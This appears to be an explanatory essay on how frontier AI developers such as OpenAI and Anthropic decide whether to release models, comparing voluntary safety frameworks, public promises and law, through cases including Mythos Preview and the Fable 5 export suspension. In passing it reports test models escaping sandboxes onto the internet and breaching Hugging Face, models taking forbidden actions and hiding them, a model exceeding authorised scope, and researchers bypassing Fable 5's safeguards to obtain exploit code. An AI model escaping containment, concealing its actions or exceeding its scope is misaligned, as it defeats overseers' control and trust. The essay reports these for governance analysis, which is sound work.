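# Voluntary safety frameworks, mandatory rules and developers' judgement in releasing frontier AI models

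## Who decides whether a frontier model is released

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each law adds its own numerical test, usually the amount of computation used in training. The developer decides whether to release a model, based partly on its own rules, partly on statute and partly on judgement. Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses each model before sale, as drug regulators do with medicines. Outsiders can find it hard to tell what settled a given case. For example, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it said that the requirements of its own safety policy were not the reason.

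### Stages of access

A model usually reaches people in stages. While researchers train and test it, it runs inside sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's staff and systems use the model for practical work, such as writing code. In a limited release, the developer gives access only to selected outside organisations. General availability means that any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into just three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

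A safety review held only at launch would miss harm that a model causes during testing. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, got onto the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now holds that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

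A developer can also reduce risk by limiting who gets a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows "trust-based access" as one argument for deploying a dangerous model. This is the claim that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. Identity checks and gradually widening access might support such a claim. A model whose refusals a clever user can get around might therefore be acceptable to release to fifty vetted security firms but not on a public website.

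### The if-then commitment

Developers set out most of their own rules in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In its basic form, the framework commits the company to having stated safeguards in place before it goes further with a model that reaches a stated level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold). The UK government's 2023 guide for developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, adds that a company should be ready to pause development or deployment when the safeguards are missing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also includes conditions for halting in its comparison of published frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

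OpenAI's rule on biological weapons, for example, applies when tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, make a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have strong security controls around the model, and it must have working safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. The help is measured against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that does not rise as newer AI models are released.

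Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is their timing. A company makes them before it has a finished product to sell, and it can continue without delay while its model stays below the threshold. But someone still has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no numerical standard for this.

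The biological rule above belongs to a level that OpenAI calls High, where safeguards against misuse must be ready before deployment. At its Critical level, safeguards must be ready during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity, because with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI wrote its framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical, and it committed to halting further development if a model reached that level before it had. On 7 August 2026, when Astra's level was still uncertain, the company said that it was pausing internal activities on the model until they met stricter security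 controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

### One decision, from the first test to the board

OpenAI has published a detailed account of how it decides whether to release a model. The process starts with automated capability tests, which for biology cover tasks such as troubleshooting the laboratory steps in making a weapon. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a preset score at which the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report. They cannot stop the release themselves, but a bad enough report makes it awkward to go ahead.

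The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour or a study in a real laboratory. The group does not have to follow the test scores. OpenAI says its determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

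If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. That evidence might come from experts the company asks to break the safeguards, or from public bounties for anyone who finds a way round them. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different conditions, such as a narrower group of users.

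The Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. That person may reject the group's recommendation or decide without its participation; OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. An objection from the group therefore holds up a release only for as long as the chief executive chooses to respect it. That may well happen every time, but it depends on habit and concern for reputation.

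Only the board has authority over the chief executive. It may reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The framework does not require the chief executive to wait for the board's approval, so a reversal could come after the launch. A late reversal may be good enough for a model that customers use through OpenAI's own servers, since the company can switch off access. It would be of little use if the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone could have copied them by then. Ordinary employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations, but they cannot block a release.

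At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, must sometimes approve the company's Risk Report, a periodic published assessment of the overall risk from its models. Their approval is required when Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because of a low marginal risk, meaning that its model adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

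Companies sometimes choose to withhold a model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it kept GPT-6.1 Astra from public release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. She also described a trade-off, since a model that keeps strictly within scope may give up too easily when a task gets hard. In the statement CBS News reported, she gave reasons for the decision but did not say who made it, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the advisory group, the chief executive or the board had stopped the model.

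### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits an outside organization, METR, with the original proposal. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic's, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union used such frameworks as a foundation for the first laws on frontier AI. In February 2026 Anthropic removed language from its policy implying that it would pause if it could not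 keep risks acceptable. The ninth version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July.

### Four sources of obligation

A developer's claim that it did or did not have to hold a model back depends on the kind of rule in question. An obligation can come from the company's own policy, a public promise, a contract or a statute, and different people can complain of a breach in each case.

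A company's own policy works as an instruction to its staff. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", and only insiders (employees, the compliance officer and the board) have a recognised right to complain of a breach. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that a review in 2024 found a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. The lapse was small and the longer interval may have been sensible, but Anthropic itself judged the breach and changed the rule.

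The Seoul commitments are the standard example of a public promise, and a published framework is usually a public promise as well as an internal policy. When a company breaks such a promise, anybody can complain, including journalists, competitors and foreign governments, and the company may lose trust or customers as a result. Nobody can normally force the company to keep the promise, although a statement that misleads customers or investors may fall under ordinary law on deception. The company that made the promise also tends to be the one that reports on whether it was kept. OpenAI (2025), for example, wrote its own progress report on the Seoul commitments before the next summit, in Paris.

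A contract binds the parties who agreed to it, and they can enforce it in court. Suppose a hospital buys access to a model and the developer promises thirty days' notice before changing the model's safeguards. If the developer breaks that promise, the hospital can sue for its losses. A member of the public who fears that the same change will help somebody build a weapon generally has no claim, because they are not a party to the contract. In a limited release, the contract may restrict the recipients more than the developer, by limiting how they use the model and who they can share it with.

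A statute applies whether or not the company agrees to it, and the legislature chooses who enforces it. The Attorney General enforces California's law, and the European Commission enforces the European Union's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. A private citizen can usually only report a breach to them. A specific party within the company must also answer for compliance. OpenAI assigns compliance with California's law to one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and compliance with the EU's code of practice to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited.

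A company's own policy and the law can require different things of it. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

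## How a required decision differs from a judgement call

A decision is required when the rules and the facts settle what the developer must do, and it is a judgement call when the rules leave the choice to the decision-maker. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing the person in charge with someone equally competent and honest. If a policy bars the release of any model that scores above 80% on a certain test, and a model scores 85%, the replacement has to withhold it too. If the policy says to release a model when its benefits are large enough, the two people may well reach different answers without either breaking the policy.

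The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished weak from strong discretion in *The Model of Rules* (1967), an essay about how judges decide cases that the law doesn't seem to settle. An official has weak discretion when applying his instructions takes judgement. Dworkin's example is a sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant must judge who counts as experienced, but the order still binds him and he can get it wrong. If the order is to take any five men, he has strong discretion, because the order contains no standard for choosing them. Others can still call his choice stupid or careless, but they can't say that he disobeyed.

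In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the legislature sets its content before anyone drives, while a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what speed was excessive in those conditions. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they are most worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. Launches of frontier models are rare and differ a lot from one another, which gives developers a fair argument for relying on standards. But in Kaplow's examples a court or agency interprets the standard, whereas under a voluntary framework the company that wrote the standard also interprets it, often when it has a finished product ready to release.

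### Where judgement enters

Developers use judgement when they are more cautious than a rule requires, apply a vague term, weigh risk against benefit, interpret the rule, or change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the version in force when the company announced Mythos Preview, allows all of these.

The policy commits Anthropic to delaying a model in only a few situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing. It reserves the company's freedom to hold back a model in other circumstances. This is discretion in Dworkin's strong sense. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken the policy if it withheld a harmless model or released a model with a danger that the policy doesn't cover.

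Even a vaguely worded rule leaves a developer less freedom than a judgement call does. One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns models that can "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, create new chemical or biological weapons that are far more damaging than COVID-19. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" this model and many others already gave significant help, because they make such people more productive in general. Anthropic rejected that reading, saying it had meant a much bigger step, comparable to having a world-leading expert always on call, and that Mythos Preview had not reached it. The threshold still bound the company, and an outsider could argue that Anthropic had misread its own words.

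Weighing risk against benefit is harder to check. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, but its policy has no formula for comparing the two. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about how many repaired web browsers would make up for a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that shuts down a hospital network. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

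The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". To change the text, the officer and the chief executive propose a new version, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold this way on 26 May, after writing in April that it would probably change the wording. Two weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the new model had not crossed the threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, that finding looks a lot like a crossing. The revision may have been a fair correction, since the old wording arguably covered many models that nobody thought catastrophic.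 But a reader who sees only the June conclusion can't tell how much of it was due to the model and how much to the new definition.

### The Mythos Preview decision

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable and worried that it might damage the company's own computer systems. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal alignment review, a check for behaviour that developers and users don't want, before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026, the same day that version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. A day is a short time to examine a new model, and the company found some of the problems in its safety processes only after staff had started using the model. It also reported rare cases in which its models took actions they clearly should not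 have taken, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to hide what they had done.

The cyber tests worried Anthropic most. Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. The same ability can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Anthropic decided to give access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, whose terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

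On 7 April Anthropic published the system card, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. The company says in the introduction that it withheld the model "largely" because of the model's cyber abilities, and in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The footnote fits the text of the policy. Version 3.1 has four capability thresholds, and none of them is about cyberattacks.

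| Threshold in version 3.1 | What Anthropic concluded about Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident either way; with safeguards on, catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible" |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed; risk is low even under general release, with substantial uncertainty |
| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by a misaligned model | Applies to this model; risk is very low, but higher than for earlier models |
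| Automated research and development | Not crossed, but Anthropic held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model |

Crossing one of these thresholds would not automatically have kept the model off the market either. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. The policy's commitments to delay a release apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it.

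That conclusion was partly a judgement. A model can cross the automated-research threshold if AI progress runs at twice its expected rate and automation is a plausible cause. Mythos Preview had improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend would suggest, but Anthropic attributed the gain to causes other than AI speeding up the research. The company acknowledged that its overall finding of low risk "involves judgment calls", because the model got top marks on many of the objectively scored tests, which left evidence such as noisy trends and staff reports. Anthropic therefore used judgement both in finding that its policy did not prevent a general release and in deciding against one.

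The footnote also covers only one set of rules. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Its thresholds for deaths and damage are much the same as those in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and a severe enough cyberattack could reach them. The footnote does not address whether this framework, a contract or a law affected the decision, but nothing in the system card indicates that any of them required it.

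Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had put version 3.1 of its policy into effect. Among other changes, the new version made explicit that the company may pause development or deployment even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic said this had also been true of version 3.0, and that it was clarifying the language after comments from readers. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than five weeks by then, but the company did not link the change to the model. The difference between a requirement and a choice decided what happened to Mythos Preview, because a developer that did only what version 3.1 required could have put it on general sale in April.

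### The release and suspension of Fable 5

Two months later Anthropic did put a model of this class on general sale, launching Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model in two forms. In Fable 5, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only selected partners can use it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, called this split reasonable while security teams continued their work, but objected to Anthropic also restricting help with building rival AI systems.

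Ending the restriction was as much a judgement call as starting it, because the policy still had no threshold for cyberattacks by which to decide when the safeguards were good enough. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, and then decided that they were good enough. By then, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had joined its own staff in attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

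The model stayed on sale for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The government had ordered only a partial suspension, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone in order to comply.

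The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Lutnick's letter cited a broader danger. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It tested eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that every one could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check the claim.

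On 26 June a second letter let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By then Anthropic was working with the government on a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the model had gone offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access the next day.

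The June order was a requirement for Anthropic but a judgement call for the Commerce Department. One of the regulations that Lutnick cited lets the department demand a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach foreign military intelligence, which leaves the department to decide what is unacceptable. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual basis for the worry but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. In published opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department's own export bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The head of that bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic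 accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

A developer reading the export rules on 11 June could hardly have predicted the letter of 12 June. A legal order can be as hard to foresee as a chief executive's change of mind if it rests on one official's reading of a broad standard. But a legal order is easier to contest. Within weeks, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn this one, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's legal powers. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, challenged Lutnick over the new use of those powers. A customer who had wanted Mythos Preview in April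 would have struggled to find grounds to sue, because a company is normally free not to sell a product.

### Two firms with the same model

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have identical models that can break into widely used software, and both withhold them on the same Monday. Alder's published policy forbids the general release of such a model until an outside laboratory has spent 1,000 hours trying and failing to get past its safeguards. Birch's policy doesn't mention cyberattacks, but the company's chief executive thinks a release would be reckless. On that Monday, the public gets the same protection from both companies.

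In the spring a rival puts an equally capable model on general sale. Birch can reasonably conclude that attackers already have the ability and release its own model that afternoon, without having to explain why. Alder's rule has no exception for rivals' releases, so the company has to wait for the laboratory, although its delay now protects fewer people and also keeps the model from defenders who might prefer it. Alder could have written the rule differently. Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model when it is ahead of its competitors lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A clause like that spares a company from waiting for little benefit, but it makes the requirement depend on the company's own judgement of where it stands against competitors.

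Now suppose there is no rival, and both firms are running out of money. Birch's chief executive looks at the risk again and finds it smaller than it seemed in the winter. The chief executive may be sincere, since people who badly need a certain answer tend to find the evidence for it more persuasive. Nobody outside the firm could tell whether the shortage of money had influenced the new assessment. At Alder, the rule stays the same despite the shortage, so management must pass the test, break the policy openly or amend it. If Alder's procedure resembles Anthropic's, an amendment needs the board's approval, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. A determined board could do this in a week, but it would leave a dated public record that Alder weakened its cyber rule while short of cash, and some directors might be reluctant to put their names to it.

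The two firms probably differ most when the chief executive changes. Alder's new chief inherits a rule, a compliance officer and staff who have been working towards the 1,000-hour test. Birch's restriction rests on the previous chief's opinion, so if the successor disagrees, it ends without the company reversing any policy.

Outsiders can therefore plan around Alder's decision more easily than Birch's. A bank that wants to repair its systems before such models become widely available knows that it has at least as long as Alder's test takes, barring an amendment. With Birch, it has to guess what one person will decide. An engineer at Alder who learns that the laboratory stopped the test after 600 hours can report a violation, and an investigator can check the laboratory's records. An engineer at Birch can say that a release would be unwise, but the chief executive can go ahead anyway.

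Birch's flexibility is also useful, because it lets a company become more cautious as quickly as it can become less cautious. Suppose the model turns out to be dangerous in a way that neither policy anticipated, just as Mythos Preview's cyber abilities fell outside the thresholds of Anthropic's policy. Alder's rule does not cover that danger, and if its managers treat the written rules as their whole duty, they will release the model. Birch's chief executive is used to asking whether a release is wise, and might stop it.

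Alder's advantages depend heavily on how it words its rule. An outsider can check whether Alder has done 1,000 hours of testing. If the policy required only "adequate safeguards", Alder's managers could decide after the rival's launch, or when the money ran low, that the safeguards had become adequate. The engineer's complaint would then depend on what "adequate" means, and at a company organised like Anthropic, the officer who settles such questions works alongside the chief executive who wants to launch.

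## Why a developer might call its decision a judgement

Anthropic never explained why it chose to include the footnote saying that its policy was not the reason it kept Mythos Preview off the market. Six reasons are plausible: the statement was accurate; the company did not want to set a precedent; it wanted to limit its legal exposure; tests could no longer settle such questions; a firm promise to stop might help less careful rivals; and voluntary restraint earns credit. Several of these could be true at once. Anthropic has stated some of them itself, and others are guesses by outsiders.

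### No rule applied

The simplest explanation is that the decision was a judgement. No rule in version 3.1 required Anthropic to withhold the model, and the company says so in the footnote.

Anthropic also had a likely misunderstanding to prevent. It includes a section on the release decision in every system card, and earlier versions of the policy required it to determine which level of safeguards each model needed. Readers of those cards who then saw a model held back would naturally assume that the policy had blocked it.

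Accuracy explains why the sentence was written, but not why the policy had no rule on the danger that worried Anthropic most. The company wrote the thresholds and could have included one for cyberattacks, as OpenAI had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still covers the same four subjects. It was the third revision since the April announcement, so the omission of cyberattacks is probably deliberate.

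### Precedent and legal exposure

A developer that withholds one model while preparing the next for general access has a reason to call its decision a judgement, because a judgement about one model leaves the next one open. If Anthropic had written in April that its policy required it to withhold Mythos Preview, it would have publicly committed itself to the interpretation that models this good at cyberattacks can't go on general sale. Staff, customers and critics would have expected it to apply the same interpretation to the next such model. But Anthropic was already developing its next models for general access, along with the safeguards they would need. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, Anthropic did not have to show which condition of the policy it had now met.

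Anthropic may have been worried about setting a precedent, though it has not said so. It has already had a voluntary statement turn into an obligation. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which its policy required a written case on the risks of misaligned models. It published a sabotage report anyway, "consistent with that commitment".

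The same episode weakens the explanation, because it suggests that voluntary acts set precedents too. Anthropic has held back one model because of its cyber abilities. If it releases a more dangerous one without better safeguards, people will ask why, whatever it called the first decision. Anthropic also says it wants to influence other developers by example, which gives it a reason to welcome precedents.

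The legal explanation is similar. A regulator or plaintiff could cite a company's description of its own rules as evidence of what those rules require. If Anthropic had described the April decision as required, releasing a similar model later might have looked like a breach, and calling the decision a judgement avoids that problem.

No developer has given this reason either. The nearest evidence is that Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the Responsible Scaling Policy, declines to adopt any statutory definition, and deals with laws such as California's in separate documents. A cautious lawyer would want that separation, but Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most, which is also believable. The footnote would also have been an odd way to limit liability, because it doesn't address the company's legal duties, and saying nothing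 would have been safer than making a flat public claim about what the policy required.

### Tests that no longer settle the question

A rule based on a test score works only while the test distinguishes models just below the threshold from models just above it. Once models get top marks, the score doesn't show which side they are on, and somebody has to judge. Anthropic gives this reason for why it relied on judgement in finding that Mythos Preview's overall risk was low, but not for its decision to withhold the model.

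The difficulty is older than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's post announcing its rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't establish that the risk is high, because building a weapon also takes hands-on laboratory skill and materials that are hard to get. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

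The evidence about cyberattacks was much clearer. A rule could have applied to any model that can exploit zero-day vulnerabilities unaided, and OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity comes close to this. Saturated tests therefore explain why Anthropic needed judgement to assess biology and automated research, but not why it needed judgement to withhold the model.

A rule can also specify what a developer must do when tests are inconclusive. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to apply stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 protections even though it had not established that its model was dangerous. A rule like this still works when the tests are poor, but it will catch some harmless models, and more of them as the tests get worse. That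 is tolerable if the rule requires better filters, but very expensive if it requires a pause.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main published reason for avoiding firm promises to pause is competition. It describes a collective-action problem, in which a step that would help everyone if all took it may do little good, or even harm, when one party takes it alone. The same passage appears in the text that Anthropic had in force in April and in the July version. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

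1. The level of catastrophic risk from AI depends on what several developers do.
2. What matters to society is the total risk, whichever company it comes from.
3. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.
4. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe.
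5. So a developer should not promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

The conclusion is only about promises, so a developer can accept every step and still pause when it thinks a pause would help. It will call the pause a judgement because it has declined to write a rule requiring it. Anthropic adds that the situation in step 3 has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

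The table below illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Each developer scores the four outcomes from 0 to 10 by its own values. Careful cares mostly about safety and keeping enough influence to promote it, while Rival cares mostly about market share.

| | Rival pauses | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful pauses** | Careful 10, Rival 4 | Careful 1, Rival 9 |
| **Careful proceeds** | Careful 6, Rival 1 | Careful 3, Rival 6 |

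Rival does better by proceeding whatever Careful does. Careful knows this, so it expects to score 1 if it pauses and 3 if it proceeds, and it proceeds too. An unconditional promise to pause would have left it with 1. An agreement to pause wouldn't help, because Rival prefers a race (6) to a joint pause (4). If Rival's score for a joint pause were 7, both developers would prefer it to a race, but Rival would still be tempted to cheat for a 9, so they would need somebody to enforce the agreement.

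Holden Karnofsky has defended the new policy at length. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, later joined Anthropic, and led the development of version 3. He doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from a joint pause if they could trust each other. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity, much as Rival does with its score of 4.

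Karnofsky is also sceptical that a lone pause would work as an alarm. A developer may lose the ability to show that its models are safe years before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He expects that a developer that paused during that period would look alarmist, and that its competitors would find it easier to recruit and raise money. At the higher levels, the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that calls the strictest security standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought meeting such requirements on time could mean pausing for years.

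Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the old policy could make it harder to assess models honestly. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a pause that badly damaged the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. This is a real drawback of strict rules, because the people who apply them also produce the evidence that triggers them. Using outside assessors might also reduce the pressure while keeping the rule in place.

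Karnofsky accepts that it might one day be right for a developer to pause alone, but he has little confidence that anyone can write down the circumstances in advance.

Critics see the policy rewrite as a broken commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says it abandons many earlier promises, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and treats this as a matter of trust. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund mostly agree with him, since they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. However, they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

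Step 3 is the most doubtful part of the argument. A later essay by thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company can encourage good practice from second place, and that Anthropic draws others into the race by racing for the lead. If he is right, Careful's score for pausing alone should be higher than 1. If it were 4, Careful would pause whatever Rival did. The case against a lone pause therefore depends on comparing two numbers that nobody can measure, and the company estimating them earns more money if it decides to proceed.

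Any developer can also make this argument. Suppose both developers have Careful's values. Each would then pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and both would score 10. But if each mistakes the other for Rival, both proceed, and both can cite the collective-action problem as their reason. Anthropic has a partial remedy. It promises to match its competitors' safeguards, delaying its own models if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the danger. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they have.

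In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A leading developer was therefore willing to pause for that long on its own, which is some evidence against the strongest version of step 3, but little evidence about the pauses of several years that concerned Karnofsky.

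Competition can't explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, because it is a reason not to stop while rivals continue. At most, it explains why Anthropic had not written a rule that would have forced it to withhold the model.

### Credit for restraint

People tend to give a company more credit for voluntary restraint than for following a rule, and that credit helps it compete for staff, customers and investors. A developer therefore has something to gain by presenting a decision as its own choice.

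In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to seem a good fit. Amodei also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

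Investors may reward restraint too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on news of the November delay, less than two weeks after it joined the stock market. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, put the rise at 8%. But one day's price movement can have many causes, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". The rise also isn't evidence of what Anthropic wanted in April, when it had no publicly traded shares.

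Other commercial motives are possible. Anthropic might have lacked the computing power to serve a general release, or thought that scarcity would make the model look more impressive. Both are conjecture, and the company mentions neither in its account of the release decision. Records of its computing capacity that spring would help test the first explanation.

Explanations based on self-interest are weak because they fit almost anything. If Anthropic had said that its policy required it to withhold the model, a cynic could have replied that the company wanted credit for keeping its word. A company can also enjoy being praised for a decision that was right.

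### Two readings of the footnote

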